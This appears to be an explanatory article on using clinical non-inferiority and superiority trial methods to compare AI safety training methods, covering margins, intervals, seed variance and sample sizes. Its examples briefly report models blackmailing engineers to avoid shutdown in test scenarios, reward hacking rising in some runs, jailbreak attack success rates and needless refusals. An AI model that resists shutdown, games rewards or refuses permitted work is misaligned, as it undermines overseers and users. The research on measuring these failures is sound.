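# Superiority and non-inferiority trials for comparing a new alignment training method with the current one

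## What superiority and non-inferiority trials test

A superiority trial tests whether a new treatment works better than its comparator, usually a placebo or the treatment that doctors already use. A non-inferiority trial tests the weaker claim that the new treatment is not worse than the established one by more than a margin, which the investigators fix before they see any data. Drug regulators in Europe and the United States have written detailed guidance on such trials.

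A company that builds AI models faces the same choice when it considers replacing the training that keeps a model from doing harm. Machine-learning researchers have already borrowed parts of the medical design. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a non-inferiority test to check whether a classifier loses more than a set amount of accuracy on a user's own data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) judges ways of training image generators against non-inferiority margins. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points for differences in accuracy between groups and compares it with the margins of named drug trials. These papers concern accuracy and image benchmarks. No developer appears to have published such a trial on the safety of a production training method, so using the design there means adapting it from medicine.

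### Alignment training and the incumbent method

A large language model begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text but does not consistently decline harmful requests. Developers then train it further in a phase called post-training. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model behave as its developer intends. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines safety alignment narrowly as post-training that reduces harmful outputs, for instance by fine-tuning the model on good answers or optimising it towards answers that people prefer. Developers usually want other changes too, such as less deception and less flattery of the user's opinions.

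*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of alignment training at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The model first trains on synthetic documents that reflect its "constitution", a written account of how it should behave. It then trains on exemplary answers to difficult questions. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. Anthropic calls its approach Constitutional AI. The model uses the written principles to critique and revise its own responses, which reduces the reliance on human feedback (Fortune, 2026).

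The incumbent is whichever training or oversight method a developer now uses in production. An incumbent that works well can still be worth replacing, for example because it causes needless refusals. OpenAI trained its o3 model either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. The model fully answered a technically phrased question about igniting pyrotechnic material but refused a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe-completions", a method that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so that a cautious partial answer can score higher than a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained with safe-completions gave more helpful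 answers and was safer on ambiguous prompts, with similar safety on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones.

A developer may also run a non-inferiority trial because the new method is more efficient. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of the production alignment training. The model tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used some 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic called this "nearly matching" and estimated that the new procedure was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as the production one. The 65% probably overstates the method's performance slightly, because it is the best of many noisy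 scores. Whether a 7-point deficit is small depends on how large a loss the developer would accept, which a non-inferiority trial requires the developer to specify.

Superiority is the natural thing to test when a developer needs an improvement because a new type of model has made the old training inadequate. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chat conversations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but not for models that acted as agents, using software tools on their own. In fictional test scenarios, some of these models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers first taught a model the content of its behavioural specification and then trained it on conversations that followed the specification. For the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of misaligned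 actions in agentic tests was 68% at the start, 48% after training modelled on an established method called deliberative alignment, and 5% after the new training. When a new method is attractive because it costs less or leads to fewer refusals, nobody expects it to be safer, so non-inferiority is the relevant standard.

Suppose, then, that a developer has an incumbent, method A, and a cheaper candidate, method B. The base model complies with 40% of harmful test requests without safety training, with 2.0% after A and with 2.3% after B. With 5,000 requests per arm, those shares correspond to 2,000, 100 and 115 harmful responses. The share is the harmful compliance rate, and the developer has set a margin of 1 percentage point. The case is invented, but three terms attach to it easily:

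- The *untreated arm* is the same base model without the safety training under test, and it plays the part of the placebo.
- A *training run* is one execution of a training method, with its own random seed, that yields one model.
- The *estimand* is the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate: which models, which requests, which outcome and which summary.

The estimand here is the percentage-point difference in harmful compliance rate between the model trained with A and the model trained with B, over the kind of requests that the test set samples. The ratio of the two rates would be a different estimand. The same counts can be reported as 0.3 points more harmful compliance or as 15% more, and a margin stated for one does not apply to the other.

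### Why medicine compares a new drug with the established one

The most direct way to show that a drug works is to give some patients a placebo. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, quotes international guidance that calls this generally inappropriate when an available treatment prevents serious harm such as death or irreversible illness. Investigators therefore give every patient either the new drug or the established one. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) points out that the case for the new drug in such trials is often that it has fewer side effects, costs less or is more convenient.

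One of his examples looks much like the choice between A and B. The REPLACE 2 trial compared the drug bivalirudin with a standard anti-clotting drug in nearly 6,000 patients whose coronary arteries needed opening. Major bleeding was less common with bivalirudin, at 2.4% against 4.1%. The main outcome, which was death, heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure, was slightly more common, at 7.6% against 7.1%. Its odds were 9% higher with bivalirudin, and the data could not exclude an increase of 32%. The purpose of the trial was to put an upper limit on this possible harm.

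Most of the ethical objection to a placebo arm disappears when a trial uses test prompts instead of patients. Running a model without safety training in isolation deprives nobody of treatment, and researchers do it routinely. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, for example, uses the unaligned model as its baseline. A developer could therefore compare the new method, the current method and no safety training in one trial. Drug regulators consider the equivalent three-arm design (new treatment, established treatment, placebo) scientifically best but often cannot justify it. The comparison with the current method is still necessary because "better than no safety training" is far too low a standard for a model with many users.

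### Absolute efficacy, relative efficacy and non-inferior safety

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) regulates drugs in the European Union. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose consultation closed in May 2026, distinguishes three possible objectives of a non-inferiority comparison.

Absolute efficacy means that the new treatment is better than no treatment. When a trial has no placebo arm, investigators infer this by combining its results with older evidence of how much the established drug beats placebo. Showing absolute efficacy is the typical aim in drug regulation, and FDA stresses that success shows a drug is effective, not that it is as effective as the comparator. For method B, the developer can compare directly with the untreated arm, and complying with 2.3% of harmful requests is clearly better than complying with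 40%. But a method that left the model complying with 20% would also beat no training, and no developer would release that model.

Relative efficacy means that the new treatment is not worse than the comparator by more than an acceptable amount. According to the EMA, regulators commonly expect this when patients must keep a defined part of the comparator's benefit to avoid serious, long-term or irreversible harm. The developer wants to know whether relative efficacy holds for A and B.

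Non-inferior safety means that the new treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptably large amount compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. The term can mislead AI readers because "safety" in medicine refers to side effects. Safety training aims to lower harmful compliance, so in medical terms the harmful compliance rate measures its efficacy, while needless refusals and lost abilities are its side effects. Harmful compliance is a safety outcome in the medical sense only when the new method has some other purpose, such as teaching the model to write code more cheaply, and might also make the model comply with more harmful requests. The distinction also affects which guidance applies, because the FDA document expressly excludes non-inferiority designs for evaluating a drug's safety.

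### The hypotheses and the confidence-interval rule

A null hypothesis is the claim that investigators must reject before they can report success. In a superiority trial, it is that the new treatment is no better than the comparator, and in a non-inferiority trial, that the new treatment is worse by the margin or more. The FDA writes the non-inferiority null hypothesis as C − T ≥ M, where C and T are the effects of the control and the test drug and M is the margin. For A and B, an effect is a reduction from the untreated rate of 40%, so C − T is (40 − 2.0) − (40 − 2.3) = 0.3 percentage points. The untreated rate cancels, leaving B's harmful compliance rate minus A's. The table uses *d* for this difference, which is positive when B is less safe, and Δ for the margin.

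| Trial type | Null hypothesis | Success if the 95% interval for *d* lies | A and B, with Δ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | *d* ≥ 0 | wholly below 0 | not shown |
| Non-inferiority | *d* ≥ Δ | wholly below Δ | shown |
| Equivalence | *d* ≤ −Δ or *d* ≥ Δ | wholly between −Δ and Δ | shown |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. The usual approximation for the difference between two proportions uses its standard error, which here is √(0.020 × 0.980/5,000 + 0.023 × 0.977/5,000), or about 0.29 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference of +0.3 points, from about −0.27 to +0.87.

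B is non-inferior at a margin of 1 point because the upper end of the interval, 0.87, is below 1. At a margin of 0.5, its non-inferiority is unproven because the data are compatible with a larger loss. The data don't show B to be superior or inferior, since the interval extends both above and below zero.

A 95% interval corresponds to an error rate of 2.5% in a superiority or non-inferiority trial because only one end of the two-sided interval can produce a false success. If B were exactly 1 point worse than A, about one trial in 40 would still declare it non-inferior. EMA asks for 95% intervals in equivalence comparisons too, but *Through the looking glass*, a 2011 review by the statisticians Schumi and Wittes, describes 90% intervals as typical there. Some non-inferiority trials also use 90%. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* cites CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and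 shorter courses of treatment, which found a difference of +0.1 points with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, well within its margin of 8. For A and B, a 90% interval would run from −0.18 to +0.78, but using it would mean a 5% chance of wrongly passing a method exactly at the margin.

An equivalence trial seldom suits a developer, who has no reason to reject B for being safer than the current method. It makes sense for a generic drug, which should be neither weaker nor stronger than the original.

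A large enough trial can show that a method is both non-inferior and inferior. With 50,000 requests per arm and the same two rates, the interval would shrink to between +0.12 and +0.48 points. B would then be non-inferior at a margin of 1 point, or even 0.5, but also demonstrably less safe than A. Both findings can hold because the loss is smaller than the one the developer had agreed to accept. Schumi and Wittes count this among the five possible outcomes of a non-inferiority trial.

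### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "non-inferior"

When a superiority test finds no significant difference, the two treatments may be alike, or the trial may have been too small to tell them apart. If the developer had used only 1,000 requests per arm, with 20 harmful responses after A and 23 after B, the interval would run from −0.97 to +1.57. The difference would still not be significant, but the trial could no longer exclude a loss of 1.5 points. One case in the FDA guidance illustrates that even an observed difference of zero fails to show non-inferiority if the interval around it extends past the margin. A test that is too easy has a similar effect because it makes any two methods look alike.

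It is easy to reverse the burden of proof by accident, so that a new method is accepted unless the data show it is worse. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected a training method for harming general ability only if the trained model's 95% interval on some capability benchmark fell entirely below the base model's. That rule is reasonable for screening out bad candidates among hundreds, but it would be a lenient test of harmful compliance, and more lenient with less data. For example, if A gives 10 harmful responses to 500 requests and B gives 25 to 500, their separate intervals are 0.8% to 3.2% and 3.1% to 6.9%. These just overlap, so B would pass even though its observed rate is two and a half times A's. The interval for the difference runs from +0.7 to +5.3 percentage points, which shows that B is worse.

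Published safety comparisons often use wording that a non-inferiority margin would make more precise. Yuan and colleagues write that their new method "matches" the old one in safety on 620 prompts about biological risks, with standard errors shown on the chart. They also found a small regression on openly malicious requests for help with illicit acts, and argued that the extra failures were probably less severe. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's behaviour in longer conversations as "in line with" that of Opus 4.8. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". These descriptions are candid, but without a margin set in advance, readers cannot tell whether "somewhat" is within what the company would tolerate.

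Developers have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can choose one that gives the verdict they want. A developer who has seen the upper end of the interval at 0.87 can pick 0.9 and approve B, or 0.8 and keep A. For the same reason, EMA considers it rarely acceptable to relabel a superiority trial as a non-inferiority trial once it has begun, which investigators usually try after a disappointing result. It is safer to test for non-inferiority first and then for superiority, and Schumi and Wittes note that investigators may do both on the same interval without any statistical penalty. The EMA draft also allows this if the investigators have written both objectives and the order of testing into the plan.

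## What is compared: a training method or a single trained model

The interval from −0.27 to +0.87 points for A and B is based on 10,000 responses from only two models. It shows how much the difference might change if the developer sent another 5,000 requests to the same two models, but it doesn't include the variation from running A and B again to produce two new models. The developer can use the interval as it stands to claim that one model is not much less safe than the other, but needs several models from each method to make the same claim about the methods.

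### Patients, doses and randomisation

For a claim about a training method, the training run is what statisticians call the unit of replication, the thing that a trial must repeat. In a drug trial, that unit is the patient. A trial with one patient per drug would prove little, even if a nurse took each patient's blood pressure 5,000 times, because the readings would describe two people very precisely but show nothing about how other patients respond. In a trial of a training method, the counterpart of the patient is a copy of the base model that goes through one training run, and the requests are repeated measurements of that copy.

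Published safety comparisons often repeat the test over many requests without repeating the training. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on their own rewritten answers to sensitive prompts, to make them more helpful without making them less safe. They tested significance across prompts and across three splits of the data, and nearly all the prompt-level tests gave p-values below 0.001. These results are strong evidence that the trained models would also do better on other prompts of the same kind, but not evidence about what repeating the fine-tuning would produce.

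The dose is the amount of training, measured in examples, training steps or epochs (passes through the data). More training does not always make a model safer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that further training can reduce needless refusals while increasing harmful compliance. A developer should therefore fix the stopping point of both arms in advance, because picking the epoch at which B looks best on the trial's own requests would overstate B's performance.

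Medical investigators randomise because patients differ before treatment starts, and a random draw makes the groups alike on average. A developer can start every run from an identical copy of the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model), so there are no initial differences to balance. Runs still differ by chance because of the random seed, which sets such things as the order of the training examples, and because of small irregularities in how graphics processors do arithmetic. The part of randomisation that still applies is drawing the list of seeds beforehand and counting every run on it, since dropping a run because it "went wrong" removes variation that the trial is supposed to measure.

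Everything outside the method should be the same in both arms, including the starting checkpoint, the other training data, the computing power and the test procedure. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check this when one arm comes from another paper. Both DACE and an older method, MAGIC, train a model against an attacker model that learns alongside it. The team first quoted MAGIC's published scores, then re-ran MAGIC with their own data and grader. The two sets of scores differed by 0.34 points on average and by 0.75 at most. Computing power was less well matched. DACE replays old attacks, which adds roughly 25% to the number of answers the models generate in each round, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computing.

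When the new method, B, is attractive because it needs a smaller budget, that budget is part of the method, and only the other conditions have to match. Giving the automated procedure of Chen and colleagues the full production budget, for example, would have tested a different method. The number of attempts should match too. If the production model was the best of five runs of A, a fair comparison also allows B five runs, then tests the chosen models on requests that were not used to choose them.

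### Which claim a developer needs, and when

Users interact with one particular model, so before a release the developer needs a claim about how that model compares with the one now in production. A single model per arm is enough to support that claim. Developers need this kind of claim most often, because they need one for every release.

The developer needs a claim about the method when it wants to rely on runs that nobody has tested. This happens when B will become the default for later models, when the developer uses pilot runs to choose between A and B before the production run, or when a paper recommends B to others. The developer usually decides whether to switch methods before the final model exists, so it needs the claim about the method before the claim about the release.

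Showing that a training method is good on average does not remove the need to test the individual model, because the method can still produce a bad one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives an extreme case. The researchers deliberately made models misaligned and then trained them to behave more consistently. One variant reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 27.7 points on average, but the standard deviation over about 25 runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in roughly 20% of the runs. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed these failures. The runs covered five models with five seeds each, so not all of the spread comes from the seed.

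The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with B. Suppose the harmful compliance rates of its runs are normally distributed with a mean of 2.3% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About 8% of the runs would then have rates above 3.0%, which would make them worse than A's average of 2.0% by more than the margin, even though B as a method is only 0.3 points worse.

### How much identical training runs differ

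In the largest study of this question, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 25 sets of pretraining data and, for each set, three base models of a billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will not refuse it.

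The rate at which models failed to refuse varied at all three layers, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between data sets, 2.7 between base models trained on the same data, and 2.1 between repeats of the safety training on the same base model. Sampling noise in the responses added only 0.15 points. Comparing two data sets through one model each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, measured against the average of all six models per set. These were small models that failed to refuse about half of the jailbreaks according to the automated grader, so the point values don't carry over to a model that complies with 2% of requests. The relative sizes are more informative, and they show that the seed of the safety training added far more noise than the sampling of responses.

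Which jailbreaks worked depended mostly on the base model. The success rates of individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models with the same base, at 0.811 between models whose bases differed only in the pretraining run, and at 0.779 between models with different pretraining data. Fixing the seed does not remove the variation between pretraining runs. The team pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, and success rates correlated at only 0.844 between models built on any two of the three bases.

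Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to weaken safety training. They trained two small models on harmless question-and-answer data, repeated each run with five seeds, and tested the 150 saved checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. After four epochs, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. This was the widest gap they found, and part of it arose because the models did not always give the same answer to the same request. Still, a researcher with only one of those runs could have judged the damage quite differently depending on which run it was.

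In some studies, repeated runs of the same training differ by as much as the effects being measured. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that three runs of one alignment step increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points, a range of 0.67 points, which is larger than the smallest increase. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of an identical configuration differed by eight points in harm before any attack, about as much as several of the methods differed from each other. However, that study measured refusal rates on only ten prompts, so a 20-point difference between the runs reflects just two responses.

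Accuracy can be just as unstable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes before they repeated one recipe with new seeds. The three runs of that recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimated that training variation was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from the size of the test, and larger than every difference between recipes that they had tried to explain. Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of the variation itself. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Other outcomes hardly varied, as all three models reasoned in Greek and produced traces of similar length.

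A developer has to measure the variation between seeds separately for each outcome. In *Safety for Whom?*, which used two seeds for each of three recipes, seeds of the same recipe differed by at most 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers but by up to 8.0 points in the rate of needless refusals.

Large differences between methods are still clear despite the variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model three times with DACE and compared the results with three runs of MAGIC. On 2,000 jailbreak prompts, the attacks succeeded 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6% of the time against DACE, and 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1% of the time against MAGIC. The average gap is 12.8 points, and the standard deviations are 0.7 and 1.55. Even with three runs per method, a 95% interval for the gap would run only from about 9.5 to 16 points. Compliance with harmless requests was nearly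 the same for the two methods, at 94.1% and 94.2%, and the team treats that difference as noise. They describe compliance as "preserved", which is a non-inferiority claim without a margin. The spread between runs would support that claim for a margin of about one point, at least on the 250 prompts they used.

### Adding the variation between runs to the interval

The variance of the estimated difference between two methods has a run component and a request component. If the developer trains *R* models with each method and puts the same *n* requests to all of them, it is approximately

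(*s*<sub>A</sub>² + *s*<sub>B</sub>²)/*R* + *p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true harmful compliance rate across runs, and *p* is a method's average rate. The first term is the run component, and the other two make up the request component.

If the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.5 points for both A and B, then with one run each, variation between runs adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 squared points to the variance of the estimated difference. Variation between requests adds 0.084, about a sixth as much. The standard error grows from 0.29 to 0.76 points, and the interval widens to between −1.20 and +1.80. At a margin of 1 point, we can therefore conclude non-inferiority for the two models but not for the two methods.

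| Runs per method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | B non-inferior at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | −1.20 to +1.80 | not shown |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.68 to +1.28 | not shown |
| 10 | 0.37 | −0.42 to +1.02 | not shown |
| 20 | 0.33 | −0.35 to +0.95 | shown |

The table assumes that the observed difference stays at +0.3, that the developer knows the standard deviation, and that the request component stays fixed. The last assumption is slightly pessimistic, because when more models answer the same requests, the random variation in individual answers averages out, leaving only the variation from which requests are in the test set.

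More requests cannot replace more runs. With one run per method, the interval would still extend to +1.69 even with unlimited requests. The developer also cannot estimate the run-to-run standard deviation from a single run per method, and has to get it from another source.

Half a point is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. Yu and colleagues measured success rates of 2.3%, 1.8% and 3.3% for their three MAGIC runs on a set of 337 adversarial prompts. These rates are close to those of A and B, and their standard deviation is about 0.75 points. One changed answer moves the rate by 0.3 points, so much of that spread may come from individual answers rather than from a difference in the models' general safety.

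Developers can get both kinds of interval by resampling their data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) does this for three trained models that score answers. It computes one set of intervals by resampling only the prompts, and a second, wider set by resampling the scoring models as well. Reporting both would let readers see which claim the data support, although the wider interval is a rough estimate when there are only three trained models to resample.

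### When a frontier run cannot be repeated

A developer can train a small model twenty times per method, but repeating the full training of a frontier model that often is impossible. Chang and colleagues mention a project that pretrained ten models of seven billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Frontier models are much larger. A developer can instead train smaller models, repeat only the post-training, or make a weaker claim.

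Researchers usually use smaller models as stand-ins. *Position* (2025) proposes that frontier laboratories should have to release small "analog" versions of their models, and argues that these are useful across alignment research. Much of its evidence concerns training large models on data from small ones, not predicting how a large model will respond to a training method. The evidence on prediction is mixed. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models of up to 750 million parameters to predict which pretraining data would give better models of one billion. Their benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, and the predictions were more reliable on those where the models' scores spread widely compared with the noise. On a safety test where every candidate complies with about 2% of requests, there is little such spread.

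Training settings also matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that gradient-based scores for 23 data recipes agreed closely between a small and a large version of GPT-2 when the learning rate was low, and less closely when it was high.

Safety also seems to depend on model size in ways that tests on small models can fail to show. *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety scores levelled off at around four billion parameters in several model families, and suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity for complex safety behaviour. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proves that if the effort needed to hold a risk at a fixed level grows with model size as a mixture of power laws, curves fitted to small models underestimate how steeply that effort rises for large ones. Canale does not claim that this describes current frontier models.

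A method can improve one model's answers and worsen another's. On one benchmark, the rewriting procedure of Manoranjan and colleagues made the answers of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model more helpful, with 53% wins and 30% losses against the original answers. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the result was 23% wins and 55% losses. The two models also belong to different generations, so size may not fully explain the difference.

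A non-inferiority trial must measure how much the two methods differ, not only which is better, because the margin is a limit on the size of the difference. DACE beat MAGIC by 13 points on the 2,000 jailbreak prompts with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, but with the 14-billion version, the attack success rates in single runs were 7.5% and 7.6%. Testing on a small model can help a developer discard poor candidates and roughly estimate how much runs vary, but it cannot show that the loss on the production model stays below 1 point.

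When A and B are both post-training methods, repeating only the post-training is the better option. The developer starts every run from the production base model and so avoids the most expensive stage. However, this leaves out variation between base models. In the results of Chang and colleagues, the estimated average for a data set had a standard error of 2.93 points with four rounds of safety training on one base model, and 2.43 points with one round on each of two base models. Some of the base model's influence cancels in a comparison of A and B because both methods start from the same one, but B may still suit this base model and not the next. The study does not measure the size of that effect, because its main experiment gave every model the same safety training. The developer can therefore claim non-inferiority only for this base model, and should test again when a new one arrives.

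If even the post-training is too expensive to repeat, the late checkpoints of a single run may indicate how much results would vary between runs. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models with different initialisations or data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also tended to vary more across the last few checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. Saving and testing late checkpoints takes little extra compute. But the finding concerns capability benchmarks during pretraining, so a developer would have to confirm that it holds for safety training before using checkpoint variation to calculate a confidence interval.

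The option that takes the least extra work is to limit the claim to one model. The original interval is then valid, and B's model passes. However, any further training creates a new model that needs its own test, and attacks found on the old model may be a poor guide to the new one's weaknesses. In the jailbreak study, the attack template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

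This narrow claim is the honest choice for most releases, and it covers what matters to users. A developer who wants to make B the standard method should repeat the post-training runs.

### What the estimand has to fix

The estimand also has to specify how the models are tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that more data reduces the error from random variation between requests, wordings and repeated answers, but adding requests does not remove the effect of choosing one temperature, model or scoring method. The plan should therefore name one setting for the main result and list others as checks.

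*Requests and attackers.* Testing a model on a fixed list of prompts measures something different from testing it against an attacker who searches for weaknesses. With the same grader, the DACE model gave harmful answers to 12% of 320 plain requests and to 43% when an automated attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, could rewrite them. A trial with attackers has to fix the attacker, its budget and what counts as success. In another test, 37.5% of individual attack strategies worked against the DACE model, but at least one of ten strategies worked for 79% of the requests. Each arm should also face attacks developed against it. Reusing attacks found on A's model may make B look safer than it is, because those attacks fit A.

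Sampling temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased average harmfulness for every Llama-based model but made no clear difference for the Mistral-based ones. The temperature used in a trial can therefore favour one arm, and the natural choice is the setting that users will get.

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Manoranjan and colleagues tried a system prompt that told models to assume the user had good intentions. On a benchmark of 3,267 prompts, it made one model's answers more helpful on balance and another's less helpful. If B will go into production with a new system prompt, that prompt is part of method B. Otherwise, both arms should use the current one.

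A test that counts every answer other than a refusal as a failure would penalise a method that teaches the model to give safe partial answers, such as OpenAI's safe-completions. Simple counts also don't measure how bad the answers are. Fraser and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning led a Llama model to fulfil more hateful requests, while the toxicity of what it wrote changed much less. The plan must specify how to count gibberish and answers that begin with a refusal but then help. If gibberish counts as safe, a training run that breaks the model will look like a success. Automated graders also make errors, so the plan should name the grader.

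For the method claim, the estimand for A and B could then be the average harmful compliance rate over training runs of B from the production base model, minus the same average for A. The requests come from a defined population, and no attacker rewrites them. Each model answers each request once, with the production system prompt and temperature. An answer counts as harmful if it gives substantial help with the request, whatever else it contains. For a claim about one release, the estimand uses the rates of the two named models instead of the averages.

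### Comparing oversight methods on a fixed model

Some oversight methods, such as a filter that screens the model's answers, leave the model unchanged. The developer can then compare the old filter with the new one on the same model. The model is not retrained, so the run component disappears, unless the filter is itself a trained model and the claim is about the method used to train it. The outcome is the share of requests for which a harmful answer gets past the filter. The result applies only to the model in the trial, because another model may fail in ways the filter misses.

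Yu and colleagues include such a comparison, quoting results from the MAGIC paper. One of the attacks appends optimised text to the prompt. On one Qwen model, a defence called Self-Eval cut that attack's success rate from 44% to 29%. Another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 75% of the time without Self-Eval and 89% of the time with it. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have approved a defence that appears to make the model more vulnerable to the second.

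When the model answers a single question, the developer can save its answers and run both filters on them. That does not work for an agent that takes many steps, because blocking one action changes what the agent does next, so the developer has to run the whole task separately under each filter. Saved answers are also inadequate against an attacker who can adapt to the filter.

Oversight that supplies the reward during training is part of the training method, so comparing two versions of it also requires repeated training runs. Yu and colleagues replaced the grader that scored DACE's answers during training and trained one new model. Its attack success rate on the 2,000 jailbreak prompts was 7.4%, compared with 6.8% for the original model. That 0.6-point difference is about what they would expect from changing the seed.

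## The tests and the number of observations they need

The power of a trial is the chance that it succeeds if the two methods have the rates that the developer expects. A trial with low power will often fail even when the new method is good enough, so the developer should calculate beforehand how many requests the trial needs. The numbers below are for comparing two specific models. A claim about the training methods must also allow for variation between training runs.

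### Requests per arm

The number of requests depends on *D*, the distance between the true difference in harmful compliance rates and the limit the confidence interval must stay below. For superiority, the limit is 0, so *D* is the expected gain. For non-inferiority, the limit is the margin, so *D* is the margin minus any expected loss.

The upper end of the interval lies *z*<sub>α</sub> standard errors above the observed difference, where *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96 for a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The observed difference also varies by chance. To keep the upper end below the limit in 90% of trials, the true difference must lie a further *z*<sub>β</sub> = 1.28 standard errors down. *D* therefore has to equal (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) standard errors, and solving for the number of requests per arm gives

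*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / *D*²

The first factor is about 10.5 at these settings, which the table uses throughout.

| Test | True rates of A and B | *D* (points) | Requests per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority, margin 1 point | 2.0% and 2.0% | 1.0 | 4,120 |
| Non-inferiority, margin 1 point | 2.0% and 2.3% | 0.7 | 9,020 |
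| Non-inferiority, margin 0.5 points | 2.0% and 2.0% | 0.5 | 16,480 |
| Superiority | 2.0% and 1.5% | 0.5 | 14,450 |
| Non-inferiority, margin 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 for both | 0.005 | 840,000 |

With 5,000 requests per arm, the trial of A and B has 95% power if B is exactly as safe as A, but only about 67% if B's true rate is 2.3%. The developer whose interval ended at 0.87 was therefore somewhat lucky. If the margin were 0.5 points and B were truly 0.3 points worse, the trial would need about 110,000 requests per arm, because *D* would be only 0.2.

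The table shows that the number of requests needed depends more on the distance than on the type of test, even though non-inferiority trials have a reputation for being large. Proving a gain of half a point takes nearly as many requests as ruling out a loss of half a point.

Although the first and last rows look very different, the margin in both is half the incumbent's rate, and both designs need roughly the same number of harmful responses, 82 to 84 per arm. When harm is rare, almost all sampled responses are harmless, so each arm needs many more observations to reach that number.

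Many public safety benchmarks are too small for such comparisons. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400. Reaching 80% power with a one-sided error rate of 5% would take 3,679 prompts per arm, and the stricter settings used here would take about 6,250. Because the harm rates are assumed, these figures describe the size of each test suite, not its quality.

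Developers should choose *D* in percentage points, because standardised effect sizes can hide a large loss. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares language models with and without an added safety layer. It planned for at least 197 conversations per model, enough for 80% power to detect a Cohen's *h* of 0.20, conventionally a small effect. An *h* of 0.20 is a change of about 10 percentage points near 50%, but from A's rate of 2.0% it would be a rise to 5.7%, nearly triple the harmful compliance.

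### Giving both models the same requests

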